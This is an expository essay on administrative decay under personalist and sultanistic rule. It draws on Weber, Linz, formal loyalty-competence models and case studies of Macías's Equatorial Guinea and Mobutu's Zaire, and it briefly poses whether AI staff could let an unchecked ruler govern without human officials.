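# Administrative decay under one-person rule, and whether AI could prevent it

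## What personalist and sultanistic rule mean, and what decays under them

Administrative decay is a lasting loss of a state's ability to do its ordinary civilian work: taxing, keeping records, applying rules and delivering services. It can happen even while ministries stay open and the payroll grows. In the twentieth century it happened in several countries whose rulers answered to nobody. This seems puzzling, because a president who could jail any citizen and dismiss any minister often could not get a road repaired or a nurse paid.

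Four rulers in three countries illustrate the problem. Mobutu Sese Seko seized power in the Congo in 1965, renamed the country Zaire and ruled it until a rebellion drove him out in 1997. Saparmurat Niyazov ran Turkmenistan from 1985 until his death in 2006, first as Communist Party chief of the Soviet republic and then as leader of the independent country. Francisco Macías Nguema won the presidency of Equatorial Guinea in 1968, the year of its independence, and held it until his nephew, Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo, overthrew and executed him in 1979. Obiang took over and was still president more than four decades later.

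In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrated the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded on a whim but has trouble getting at people out of her sight. Capitalist democracies are weak in despotic power and strong in infrastructural power, while ancient empires such as Rome and Assyria were the reverse. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ranked high on both, though Mann suspected that they had given up some infrastructural power for the sake of despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

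Mann's ancient emperors lacked infrastructural power because the techniques it depends on, such as literacy, coinage and fast communications, were still too limited. Rulers in the 1970s had telephones, aircraft and trained clerks, or could get them. When a state loses infrastructural power under those conditions, the explanation must lie elsewhere, and the obvious place to start is the relation between the ruler and the people who do the state's work.

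### Officials and retainers

The classic account of that relation comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). He described bureaucracy as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that real administrations resemble to varying degrees. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises the core of this model as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of public servants.

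Weber describes how a bureaucracy works in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Each official has defined duties and only the authority needed to perform them. Higher offices supervise lower ones and can receive complaints from below. Officials get their posts through technical qualifications, usually proven by an examination or diploma. They receive a fixed salary in money, treat the post as their main occupation and can expect promotion for seniority or achievement. The office records its decisions in writing. Officials do not own their posts or the funds and equipment they use, and they must account for that money and equipment. They owe obedience to the rules, so a superior can give orders only within the superior's own legal authority. In principle, the same limit applies to an elected president.

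Weber thought this form of administration was more precise, stable and reliable than any other because of its officials' knowledge, which came from both their training and the facts in their files. That knowledge also gives officials leverage against their masters. Weber observed that, in the long run, the trained permanent official tends to prevail over the minister nominally in charge. A ruler who fears the officials may therefore dislike the knowledge that makes them useful. Weber's model is a standard for comparison, but Hanson and Sigman (2021) note in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* that other kinds of bureaucracy can also be effective.

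For most of history rulers did without such a staff. Weber noted in *Bureaucracy* (1921) that they acted through trusted companions and court servants, whose commissions were vague and often lasted only for the business at hand. He called the developed form of this arrangement patrimonialism. It arises when a traditional chief acquires an administration and an armed force that are purely personal instruments. The chief then treats authority as a possession that he can sell, pledge or divide among heirs. The staff are retainers who owe loyalty to him personally. They have no fixed areas of responsibility, no regular promotion path and no required training, and everyone else gives way whenever the chief steps into a matter.

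Tradition still limits what a patrimonial ruler can do. Weber used the term sultanism for government that runs mainly on the ruler's own discretion. He saw the transition between patrimonial rule and sultanism as gradual.

### Linz's sultanistic regime

Scholars used Weber's concept of patrimonialism widely but neglected its extreme form, sultanism, until the political scientist Juan Linz revived the term in the 1970s. *A Theory of Sultanism 1* (Chehabi and Linz, 1998) traces the revival to the murder of Jesús de Galíndez, whom Linz knew. Linz had been studying Francisco Franco's Spain, which did not fit the model of totalitarianism that scholars had built on Hitler and Stalin, and he had classed it as "authoritarian", a dictatorship with limited pluralism. Galíndez, a representative of the exiled Basque government, had taught law in the Dominican Republic and then written a doctoral thesis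 in New York about the inner workings of Rafael Trujillo's Dominican dictatorship. Franco's diplomats in New York treated him courteously, although he belonged to the side they had defeated, but Trujillo's men abducted him there, took him to the Dominican Republic and tortured him to death. Linz concluded that Franco and Trujillo were running different kinds of regime, and he borrowed Weber's term for Trujillo's.

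In Chehabi and Linz's ideal type, a sultanistic ruler governs at his own discretion, unconstrained by binding rules or commitment to an ideology. People serve him out of fear and for rewards, not out of belief in a cause or because he has real charisma. He picks his staff himself, often from among relatives, friends, business partners and men who have done violence for him, and their standing depends entirely on their submission to him. His arbitrary decisions repeatedly override civil service norms, and corruption spreads to every level of society. No actual regime fully matches the type. Chehabi and Linz count Mobutu and Macías among the clearest African cases, though Macías was less remarkable for enriching his family than for ruling arbitrarily and destroying his society.

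Sultanistic rule affects administration most directly by blurring regime and state. Chehabi and Linz use "regime" to mean the way people allocate, use and abuse power in a country; the state is the apparatus of civil servants, soldiers and judges. An observer could tell the two apart in Franco's Spain, and a state apparatus that is distinct from the regime can usually pass to the next government with modest changes. Under a sultanistic ruler, jurisdictions, channels of appeal and general rules may all exist on paper, and in richer countries partly in fact, but the ruler and his associates bypass them whenever it suits them. Jean-Claude Duvalier, who ruled Haiti after his father François, reshuffled his cabinet about twice a year, sometimes on his wife's advice. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos let technocrats write development plans that helped to secure foreign loans, then allowed so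 many exceptions that the plans meant little. An apparatus run this way is less useful to whoever inherits it, whereas Weber's bureaucracy normally goes on working even for a revolutionary government or an occupying army.

Calling a regime sultanistic cannot explain its broken rules and corruption, because the definition already includes both. The definition does not settle whether schools and clinics stop working, and the evidence in Chehabi and Linz on that question is mixed. Trujillo, Mobutu and the first Somoza in Nicaragua all began by strengthening the state after a period of institutional decay. A ruler may tolerate or even improve an efficient office if it brings in money, and in a modern society the post office and the non-political courts may treat most people much as they would under any government. Sultanistic rule undermines administration, but how far it does so, and which offices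 it affects first, varies from country to country.

Some scholars find the term "sultanism" orientalist because it turns an Islamic title into a byword for arbitrary rule, and Weber did call the Near East the classic home of sultanism. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn proposed "discretionary neopatrimonialism" instead. Chehabi and Linz reply that a concept can be separated from the history that suggested it. They add that Weber also applied the term to China, that the sultanate was a secular office, and that the Ottoman historian Halil İnalcık used Weber's concepts without any disparaging sense. But they grant that recent scholarship tends to reject the description for the Ottoman Empire itself. Their reply defends the concept better than the word, because if the Ottoman sultans were not sultanistic, the label is misleading about the people it came from. Chehabi and Linz keep it mainly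 because political scientists already know it. They also concede that "neosultanistic" would be more exact, since Weber was writing about traditional authority and their own cases are modern states.

### Neighbouring categories

Barbara Geddes's category of the personalist regime is broader than sultanism and has fewer requirements. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz classify dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. Control may lie with a ruling party, the army as an institution or a royal family. If it lies with a narrow group around one dictator, the regime is personalist. A serving general counts as a personalist ruler if his fellow officers cannot restrain him. The test does not depend on ideology, family or the state of the civil service.

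The two schemes therefore classify some of the same regimes differently. Geddes and colleagues class Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as a monarchy, while Chehabi and Linz regard the later years of both shahs' rule as sultanistic. In Haiti, Geddes and colleagues count the two Duvaliers as a single personalist dictatorship, while Chehabi and Linz distinguish between father and son. François Duvalier had a base in the black middle classes and so fell short of the pure sultanistic type, but his son's regime came to match it as its circle narrowed. Chehabi and Linz do not class Stalin as sultanistic, even though he concentrated power in his own hands, because he did not raise his relatives to political prominence and he ruled for a purpose beyond enrichment.

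Treating personalism as a fixed category also makes it harder to see how regimes change. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that it is hard to say when a military or party dictatorship has become a personal one. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, therefore treat personalism as a matter of degree, which researchers can score year by year. A dictatorship can also move the other way and become an institutionalised autocracy, in which a party, an army or some other body can still constrain the ruler. This requires the ruler's allies to keep a credible ability to remove him, so a party that only applauds him does not qualify. A dictatorship can still have a capable administration. The Loop's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* sorts governments by how far they comply with rules, and places Singapore and the United Arab Emirates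 among a handful of "institutional autocracies" with high state capacity. It classes most authoritarian regimes as weak.

The remaining term, neopatrimonialism, describes a way of ruling that can occur under more than one type of regime. *What Neopatrimonialism Is* (von Soest, 2010) uses Gero Erdmann and Ulf Engel's definition of it as a mixture of patrimonial and legal-rational domination. Formal rules and personal favours both operate, and a citizen dealing with an official cannot be sure which will apply. Chehabi and Linz place sultanistic regimes at the far end of the neopatrimonial range, where the ruler has fewer clients and wider discretion.

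In *Personal Rule*, Jackson and Rosberg (1984) described how African politicians and officials lived under such a system. Constitutions and regulations existed, but people expected one another to evade them, and what someone could do depended more on the resources at hand than on their office. They added that personal regimes rarely penetrated or controlled their societies, which is the same puzzle Mann raised.

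### What it is that decays

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what its rulers decide. Hanson and Sigman divide it into raising revenue, keeping order by force, and administering, and they argue that the three support one another. To tax people, for example, a government must find them, keep records on them, trust its collectors and compel those who refuse. Administrative decay concerns the civilian part of state capacity. Payroll size doesn't measure it, since a ministry can hire more staff and still get less done.

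Administrative decay is different from small government, corruption and state collapse. Hanson and Sigman cite Francis Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope and its strength, by which the United States government takes on relatively few tasks but is very strong within them. Corruption can occur in an office that still works, as when a clerk demands a bribe for a building permit but then issues a valid one and files a copy. The office has decayed when the bribe buys a worthless permit, or when there is no longer a file to put the copy in. State collapse is more advanced than decay. Geddes and colleagues code countries that lack a central government separately from autocracies, whereas in a decayed state the ruler still holds the capital, commands troops and sends ambassadors abroad.

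Neglect by choice is harder to separate from decay. If a ruler stops paying for rural clinics, that is at first a decision, and Hanson and Sigman warn against mistaking a state's unwillingness for inability. A useful test is whether the ruler could still reverse the decision. While the nurses, the supply lists and the people who know how to run a clinic are still there, money would reopen it within months. The neglect has become decay once they are gone and an order to reopen the clinics would no longer work.

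Researchers usually have to infer all this from results. Brambor's *The Lay of the Land* describes how the political scientist Hillel Soifer inferred administrative capability from vaccination rates, fiscal capability from the share of workers in formal jobs, and coercive capability from low violent crime. For a single country, the plainest signs are whether the government pays its employees and collects taxes from ordinary households and firms, whether lorries can use the roads after the rains, and whether a clinic has someone who can treat a patient.

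Any one of these signs can mislead. Vaccination rates may hold up because a foreign charity is running the vaccinations. Total revenue can look healthy when most of it is rents, meaning income from oil, minerals, aid or loans that reaches the ruler without broad taxation. Official statistics are least reliable where decay is worst, because a ministry that no longer inspects its clinics does not know which of them are open. The case for decay is much stronger when several signs worsen together over years.

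### A ruler without officials

Weber called it an illusion to think that continuous administrative work could be done without officials working in offices, and every ruler discussed so far had to find such officials and keep them obedient. Artificial intelligence puts Weber's claim in doubt. A one-person AI-backed state is a hypothetical state in which one person rules with few human officials, relying mainly on automated force and AI staff, meaning AI systems that do the work of officials. Its ruler could be as unchecked as Mobutu or Macías without depending on the same kind of subordinates. Whether its administration would decay as theirs did depends on how much of the damage came from the ruler's dealings with human staff and how much from the ruler's own decisions and sources of income.

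## Appointing loyal officials over able ones

A bureaucracy in Weber's sense hires people for their proven ability, but a ruler whose officials could overthrow him also has to worry about their loyalty. Abler officials do better work but may be more dangerous to him, a problem political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off.

Dictators often prefer not to hire able officials, and several formal models try to explain why. Able officials are not obviously more likely to betray a ruler than less able ones. A dictator can also pay lavishly for loyalty and punish treason with death, so he should find it easier than an elected president to keep talented people in line.

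### Why an able adviser may be more dangerous

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first of these models in their paper "Dictators and Their Viziers". It has a dictator, his chief adviser or vizier, and an outside enemy who wants the dictator's place. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists compared the model to the toy models of the atom in school physics, which give a rough idea of how things work but are no use for precise forecasts.

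The dictator moves first and picks a vizier, knowing how competent each candidate is. An enemy then appears and invites the vizier to change sides. The vizier has to judge whether the enemy is strong enough to win with his help, and a more competent vizier judges more accurately. He then joins the plot or stays loyal. Only a dictator who survives can reward loyalty or punish treason.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 enemies are strong. A vizier gains 10 by joining a strong enemy and loses 10 by joining a weak one, compared with staying loyal. A mediocre vizier judges an enemy's strength correctly seven times in ten, so 14 of the 20 strong enemies and 24 of the 80 weak ones look strong to him. Fewer than half of those 38 are strong, so he would lose on average by joining them, and he never betrays the dictator. An able vizier judges correctly nine times in ten. He sees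 26 enemies as strong, and 18 of them are, so he gains on average by joining them, and those 18 overthrow the dictator.

The able vizier and the mediocre one are equally selfish. The mediocre one stays loyal only because he cannot trust his own judgement enough to risk his life on it. Higher pay helps less than one might expect, because the vizier collects it only if the dictator survives, so the dictator's promises lose value just when a strong enemy appears. The model predicts that dictators will give up some competence for safety, and that weak and vulnerable dictators will give up the most.

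The model relies heavily on the assumption that the same ability makes an official both useful to the ruler and good at judging plots. That is plausible for a chief minister or a head of intelligence, but much less so for a water engineer, who may be excellent at the job without being able to predict a coup. Taken literally, the model explains bad appointments near the top of the administration but not in the rest of it.

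*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In each period, the dictator hires either a competent or an incompetent subordinate, who carries out a task such as economic policy rather than judging an enemy, and who also decides how loyal to be. More loyalty gives the dictator a better chance of surviving. If the dictator falls, the subordinate may find a job with the next one. Competent subordinates are more likely to find such a job, so they have less reason to defend the current dictator. The danger in hiring them is therefore less that they will betray the dictator than that they will do little to protect him from a coup.

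This mechanism could apply further down the hierarchy than Egorov and Sonin's, since a good engineer can expect to be useful to any government. However, it requires a successor who values competence. If an official expects the next ruler to be just as suspicious of talent, or to execute everyone who served the current one, his ability gives him no reason to withhold loyalty.

Zakharov's model predicts that dictators who care about economic performance will hire better people and lose power sooner. It also predicts that dictators who give more weight to the future will hire incompetent subordinates more often. The second prediction conflicts with the economist Mancur Olson's familiar argument, cited in *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), that rulers with short horizons are the ones tempted to plunder. A ruler who expects decades in power has good reason to look after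 the economy he will be taxing. But he also has more years in office to lose, and in Zakharov's model he protects them by hiring people who have nowhere else to go. Long rule therefore brings no better economic performance on average.

### When the weaker official is the better choice

The ruler's choice depends partly on how much he would lose by being overthrown. Again with invented figures, an able official produces 100 for the ruler and betrays him with probability 0.20, while a weaker one produces 60 and betrays him with probability 0.05. If *L* is the ruler's loss from being overthrown, in the same units, the able official is worth 100 − 0.20*L* to him and the weaker one 60 − 0.05*L*. The ruler does better with the weaker official when 0.15*L* is greater than 40, which means when *L* is greater than about 267.

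A ruler who could retire comfortably abroad after losing power might put *L* at 100, which makes the able official worth 80 to him and the weaker one 55. A ruler who expects to be hanged might put *L* at 1,000, which makes the able official worth −100 and the weaker one 10. The officials are the same in both cases, but the second ruler chooses the weaker one and gives up 40 units of work because he would lose more if he fell from power.

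A ruler's own past conduct can raise *L*. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* describes a later model by Egorov and Sonin in which a leader chooses both whom to repress and whom to appoint. A leader who has never repressed anyone may find an able adviser worth the risk. One who has persecuted his opponents can expect the same treatment if they win, so it is too dangerous for him to appoint an adviser who might spot the likely winner and defect. Repression therefore makes further repression more likely and leads to worse appointments later.

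The threshold also depends on the other figures in the example. The 40 units are the difference that ability makes to the ruler, which may be much smaller than the difference it makes to the country. If most of his income comes from rents that arrive whoever runs the ministries, the difference might be only 10, and the weaker official becomes the better choice once *L* passes 67. A strong party or army raises the threshold if it makes treason less attractive to ambitious people. If it cuts the able official's probability of betrayal to 0.10, the threshold with the original 40 units rises to 800. The trade-off should therefore be mildest in institutionalised autocracies and harshest where the ruler is afraid of being overthrown and lives on oil revenue.

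According to Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, the political scientists Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev disagree that a dictator should want mediocre people around him. They argue that a ruler always has an incentive to employ skilled guardians and can protect himself by limiting the resources he gives them, so he hires incompetent guardians only by mistake. Both pairs of theorists admit that parts of their mechanisms are very hard to measure.

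Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the best choice of deputy depends on the ruler's own ability. The deputy himself can attempt a coup and become the next dictator, so the ruler may choose to have no deputy at all. An incompetent ruler does best alone, since he would have to share too much of his income to keep any deputy from trying. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Large rents also favour ruling without a deputy, because they make the ruler's job more tempting. Rulers of middling ability pick someone neither very able nor useless, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a highly capable ruler can safely appoint a highly capable deputy, if he can find one. Kemal Atatürk, who governed Turkey for fifteen years, had İsmet İnönü,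 a gifted diplomat and strategist who later succeeded him. Atatürk's case shows that personal rule does not force a ruler to surround himself with mediocre officials.

### Moving ministers and dismissing technocrats

A ruler who needs able people can also employ them but dismiss them before they become entrenched. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* models when he will do so and tests the model's predictions against the records of actual cabinets. In the model, an experienced minister brings the leader greater political returns but would be more threatening in a coup, and each minister's capacity to stage one grows over time. A minister also weighs his current post against a chance at the leadership.

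Jean-Claude Duvalier reshuffled his cabinet in Haiti twice a year. Chehabi and Linz quote a description of his ministers as working in a climate of insecurity and paranoia. A minister who expects to lose his post within months has little reason to start longer projects and little time to learn what his department does. Fast turnover at the top does not by itself ruin an administration, though. Governments in the French Fourth Republic (1946–58) lasted about six months on average, but the permanent civil service kept working. Reshuffles do the most damage where officials below the minister are replaced along with him.

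Rulers also use methods other than dismissal. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus mostly moved his subordinates from one post to another, which kept them from building strong bases of their own, and retired them on grounds of age or health. Baturo and Olar note that he did the same during the mass protests of 2020, although his officials had failed to foresee them. They regard this as typical of many long-lasting autocrats. Mobutu also regularly rotated his officials. Rotation keeps some experience within the state, but it puts people in charge of things they do not know.

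Duvalier did hire able people when he had a use for them. He once fired his ministers and brought in well-regarded young experts to clean up the government and impress the United States, but he soon dismissed several of them. According to an account quoted by Chehabi and Linz, he dismissed some because his wife objected to them and others because they actually intended to do the job.

In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos kept the technocrats whose plans helped him borrow abroad, though he continued to make exceptions to them. In 1981 he announced that he would let the technocrats run things, which pleased American officials and the staff of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But he chose his former driver, Fabian Ver, as chief of staff of the armed forces, a post whose holder might be able to overthrow him.

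The contrast between Ver and the economists fits the models fairly well, since Marcos appointed able people where they brought in money and loyal ones where he was most vulnerable. Duvalier's dismissals fit less well. Honest technocrats threatened his associates' incomes more than they threatened his survival, and a ruler may get rid of able officials because they would stop the stealing. From outside, this motive is hard to distinguish from fear of losing power, and it has the same effect on a ministry.

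Some armed forces, however, have been both skilled and loyal to the ruler. Under the last shah, Iran's army was highly professional but closely bound to him, and Nicaragua's National Guard was loyal to the Somoza family and fought well in the civil war. Chehabi and Linz conclude that one should distinguish an armed force's professionalism from its autonomy. A ruler can sometimes have both skill and obedience if the skilled people depend on him for everything.

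### Tests on personnel records

Anecdotes can exaggerate how often loyal officials are incompetent, because competent ones are less likely to become the subject of a story. Complete lists of the people a regime could have appointed are better evidence. Scharpf and Gläßel assembled one for Argentina under its last dictatorship, covering all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the regime's kidnappings and killings. They measured ability by each officer's rank in his graduating class.

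Officers from the bottom of the class were much more likely to join the battalion. After adjusting for factors such as age, army branch and the literacy rate of the home province, an average infantry officer who had graduated first had a 2.5% chance of serving in it, compared with 9% for one who had graduated last. These estimates are quite uncertain (the second could be anywhere from 5% to 14%), but the direction is clear.

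Scharpf and Gläßel begin their explanation with the officers rather than the ruler. The Argentine army retired officers it repeatedly passed over for promotion. Weak graduates could foresee this, and they could prove their worth by doing secret police work, which better-placed colleagues avoided. Members of the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than comparable officers and retired at higher ranks. Scharpf has since extended the argument in a book, and the University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that he sees the same career logic in terrorist organisations and companies.

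The leadership's placement of recruits shows its preferences more directly. Recruits could ask to join the battalion but could not choose their department, and those with poor academy records were more likely to be placed in the one that carried out the kidnappings. Academy rank predicted promotion in the rest of the army but had no measurable effect inside the battalion, though a sample of only 152 officers is weak evidence that rank didn't matter there. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that superiors with weak records preferred subordinates who would not outshine them. This matters for administrative decay because it would explain why mediocre people are preferred even for posts that could never threaten the president, since the department heads who choose them are protecting their own positions.

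The Argentine case also shows how a regime can contain the damage. The best graduates went on to the higher staff college and became generals, so the regime could put underachievers in the secret police without giving up a professional army. Argentina had a military junta, though, and its army had promoted on merit for decades. A ruler who fears the whole officer corps might not keep such a system.

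China provides the best evidence that autocrats sometimes promote on performance. *Growth at the Margin* (2025) compares Chinese cities' growth with the targets set for them. Each unit by which a city beat its target raised its leader's probability of promotion by 9 to 10 per cent. But results just above the target were 1.5 to 2 times as common as expected, so at least some leaders were adjusting their output, or their figures, to reach it. Such a system rewards officials for meeting the measured target, which is not always the same as governing well.

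*The Logic of Authoritarian Political Selection* (2018) asked more than 300 Chinese government officials to choose among invented candidates for entry-level posts, varying the candidates' qualities at random to isolate the effect of each. The officials favoured competence, loyalty and having relatives in government. The preference for family connections competed with merit, but it had little to do with protecting the ruler from a coup.

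Bulman finds that Beijing lets people with deep local roots govern provinces that are hard to run, even important ones, because it needs their knowledge. In a crisis it sends in loyalists, but in a balanced way. This fits the worked example, in which the ruler accepts more risk as the value of ability rises. The finding is less informative about Mobutu or Macías, because for most of the time since Mao the Communist Party has been able, as an institution, to discipline ambitious officials and, at times, its own leaders.

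There is less evidence that appointing loyal officials then weakens an administration. *Shocks, Elites, and State Capacity* studies imperial China, using records that include more than 40,000 members of the ruling clan of the Qing, the last dynasty. Shocks, especially foreign conquest, shifted appointments towards the emperor's relatives. This shift was correlated with less efficient tax collection, but conquest can damage tax collection regardless of who is appointed. The shift was smaller and ended sooner where the centre had better information, since a ruler who can see what his officials are doing has less need to rely on relatives.

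For modern dictatorships, the link between appointing less able officials and administrative decay is still mostly an inference. Blattman and colleagues list incompetent subordinates among the possible reasons why economies grow more slowly under personalist rulers. They cite work by Zakharov, by Egorov and Sonin, and by Mingcong Pan, whose unpublished 2025 manuscript covers personalisation and governance in China. Their own tests cover investment, public services and conflict, but not the ability of officials. The research as a whole gives good reason to think that insecure rulers pass over able people for sensitive posts, but it does not show how much of a country's decay results from this.

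### Equatorial Guinea under Macías

In the models, a ruler declines to hire able people. Francisco Macías Nguema went further and drove them out of the country or killed them.

Equatorial Guinea became independent of Spain in October 1968 with perhaps 300,000 inhabitants, very few of whom had been to university. Nigerian labourers grew its main export, cocoa, on largely Spanish-owned plantations on the island of Fernando Poo (now Bioko). Spaniards also held many of the technical and commercial jobs. Macías had risen through the lower ranks of the colonial administration and won the presidency in an election. Within six months he had quarrelled with Spain and accused his foreign minister, Atanasio Ndongo, of attempting a coup. Ndongo died. Most of the Spanish residents left, and the country lost much of its skilled workforce before it had trained replacements.

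Over the next few years Macías turned on the educated Guineans who remained, and by 1972 he was president for life. Most of the first cabinet and many assembly members, senior civil servants and teachers were executed or died in prison. He denounced intellectuals as a class and reportedly banned the word "intellectual". Anyone with a diploma had good reason to leave the country or, if already studying abroad, to stay there.

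He filled the vacancies with relatives. Chehabi and Linz report that members of his Esangui clan held all the major positions. Appointing relatives is attractive to a frightened ruler because he knows who they are but can't easily tell who is loyal. But the clan was small and came from a poor mainland district, so very few of its members knew how to run a treasury or a hospital.

By most accounts the regime killed the head of the central bank, and Macías took what remained of the national reserves, in cash, to his home near Mongomo, in the interior. From then on the state had no working institution for holding and paying out money. Officials went unpaid for long periods, and someone had to reach the president in his village to get a payment approved.

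Schools and clinics declined because they lost staff and because of deliberate policy. Macías persecuted the Catholic Church, which had run much of the education system, and the government banned private schooling in the mid-1970s. Many of the schools that stayed open taught little beyond praise of the president. In medicine he had an ideological motive that the trade-off between loyalty and competence does not cover. Chehabi and Linz describe him as a true believer in a return to African roots who purged the country of Western influence, including modern medicine. A ruler who wants no doctors is, at least at first, getting what he wants rather than giving up competence for loyalty. The result becomes decay once nobody is left who could reopen the hospital.

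Cocoa exports fell from nearly 40,000 tonnes a year around independence to well below 10,000 by the end of the 1970s. Bad appointments were only part of the reason. The Spanish planters had gone, and in 1975–76 Nigeria evacuated its labourers after they were repeatedly abused. The government then forced Guineans to work on the plantations in their place. Forced labour produced little cocoa and gave more people a reason to flee.

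Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates run from about 20,000 to 80,000, or roughly one inhabitant in fifteen to more than one in four. Estimates of refugees usually start at about 100,000, around a third of the population. The records behind these numbers are very poor. The country had no reliable census in these years, the government published almost nothing and foreign reporters could seldom get in. Much of the testimony comes from exiles, who had seen only part of what happened, and from the 1979 trial of Macías, organised by his successor, who had every reason to blame Macías alone. Even the size of the original population is uncertain. The figures for cocoa are better, because the countries that bought it kept their own records.

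The general course of events is not in doubt, but it is a poor test of the trade-off between loyalty and ability, because terror, the departure of the Spaniards, the loss of the Nigerian workers and the appointment of relatives all came within a few years of one another. Any of them would have damaged the administration. Appointing relatives probably did more to prevent recovery than to start the decline. In Zakharov's model, able officials whom one dictator rejects are still available to the next, but in Equatorial Guinea they were dead or in exile in Spain, Gabon or Cameroon.

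Relatives did not keep Macías safe either. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, who held a senior command in the armed forces, overthrew him in August 1979, after Macías had ordered the killing of members of his own family. A military court sentenced Macías to death the following month, and a firing squad of Moroccan soldiers executed him.

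## How Mobutu's Zaire weakened its administration and diverted its budget

Macías emptied his administration by killing its staff or driving them abroad. Mobutu Sese Seko kept most of Zaire's officials, and his governments went on hiring, but by the time he fell in 1997 many officials did little or no work for the state. He may have preferred this because officials who can tax or vaccinate a whole province have local knowledge and obedient subordinates, which they could use against him.

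### Why a ruler might want weak ministries

In *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988), the political scientist Joel Migdal argued that the leader of a new state needs capable agencies to carry out his policies and to win people away from landlords, chiefs and other local strongmen. But the more an agency does for people, the more they depend on whoever runs it, and a leader without broad support has little power to counter a popular agency head. According to Migdal, such leaders keep reshuffling ministers and commanders before any of them can gather a following. They also give several agencies the same job so that each watches the others. These tactics protect the leader but leave the agencies unable to do the work that would have won him support, so he never becomes secure enough to stop.

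The loyalty-competence trade-off concerns the ability of individual officials, but Migdal's leader fears the organisation they run, so he would have a problem even if they were all equally able. Reno (1997) applies Migdal's idea to Mobutu in *Sovereignty and Personal Rule in Zaire*.

A ruler who governs badly must also keep the people he harms from uniting against him. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models how he might do this. In the model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers, who can remove him only if they act together. If one group proposes to depose him, he can change both groups' taxes before the other group replies.

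In a simple example, cotton growers and traders each earn 100 a year, and the ruler takes 60 from each group. If they removed him together, each group would keep 80. When the growers propose this, the ruler threatens to confiscate their whole income. He bribes the traders to refuse by offering them that income and a refund of their own tax. Refusing would give the traders 200 this year and 40 in every later year, while joining would give them 80 every year. They would gain 120 now and lose 40 a year afterwards, so they refuse unless they look more than three years ahead. The growers can foresee this, so they say nothing and keep paying.

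The ruler therefore never has to carry out the threat or pay the bribe, and an outsider would see only a population that puts up with him. Foreign money strengthens his position. If an ally gives him another 100 a year for as long as he stays in power, he can offer the traders 300, and they would join the growers only if they looked more than five years ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that such rule is more likely where aid or natural resources let the ruler buy off opponents, where those opponents are short-sighted, and where the economy is unproductive.

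The ruler in the model can rewrite anyone's tax bill overnight, which would be hard if courts or a rule-bound finance ministry could stop him. He has a reason to keep such bodies weak, but the model assumes their weakness and does not explain it. The players in the model are producers, while the people Mobutu played off against one another were mostly politicians and officers who lived on what he gave them.

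Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, argues that a ruler may neglect public services because public investment, though it makes a country richer, also makes people outside the ruling group better able to compete for power. A road, for instance, carries tax collectors and troops, but it also lets farmers reach other buyers and opponents reach one another. Robinson's model predicts too little investment where holding power is very profitable, natural resources are plentiful and human capital is scarce. An earlier version with the same title (1999) adds that a ruler who values the future may be more likely to obstruct development, since he has more to lose from the challengers it would create. Zakharov reached a similar result about hiring.

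### Building the state up, 1965 to 1973

The Congo that Mobutu took over in 1965 met Robinson's conditions, yet he began by strengthening the state. Belgium had trained very few Congolese to run it. Emizet (1997) reports in *Zaire after Mobutu* that the colony's first university dated only from 1954, and that the army had no African officers at independence in June 1960. Soldiers mutinied within days, and the copper province of Katanga seceded. By one estimate, more than 100,000 civilians died in the next five years. But Belgium had also left a medical service that a European survey rated the best in tropical Africa, and Emizet finds that the new leaders sustained the colonial infrastructure through the turmoil.

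Mobutu restored the provinces to roughly their colonial shape and put them under a single chain of command. He personally appointed ministers, generals and judges (McNulty, 1999, *The collapse of Zaire*), and at first many Congolese did not object. In 1967 he introduced a new currency under a programme agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Inflation fell to 2.5%, and the economy grew by almost 5% a year until 1973 with little government borrowing. He also nationalised the Belgian mining company in Katanga, later renamed Gécamines, which came to provide about half of state revenue.

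During the same years, Mobutu removed the limits on his power. A 1970 constitutional amendment made his Popular Movement of the Revolution the only legal party and placed the state under it. Civil servants' promotions came to depend on party discipline and ethnic ties. A 1974 amendment made "Mobutism", the teaching of his ideas, official doctrine and effectively put him above the law. The administration still functioned, but its officials could no longer refuse him.

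### The seizures of 1973

On 30 November 1973 Mobutu announced that Zairians would take over small and medium-sized foreign businesses, including plantations, shops, workshops and building firms. In late December, 318 members of the party leadership, the cabinet and the legislature met to discuss who would get them, and most of those present became major beneficiaries. New owners received a short letter, and some of these letters gave loyalty to Mobutu as the reason they had been chosen. They had to show only that they were citizens and had a bank account.

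Emizet roughly estimates that three-quarters of the businesses went to people at the top of the party and government. Mobutu took plantations and ranches in almost every region and grouped them into a company that employed 25,000 people, more than any other employer except the state and Gécamines.

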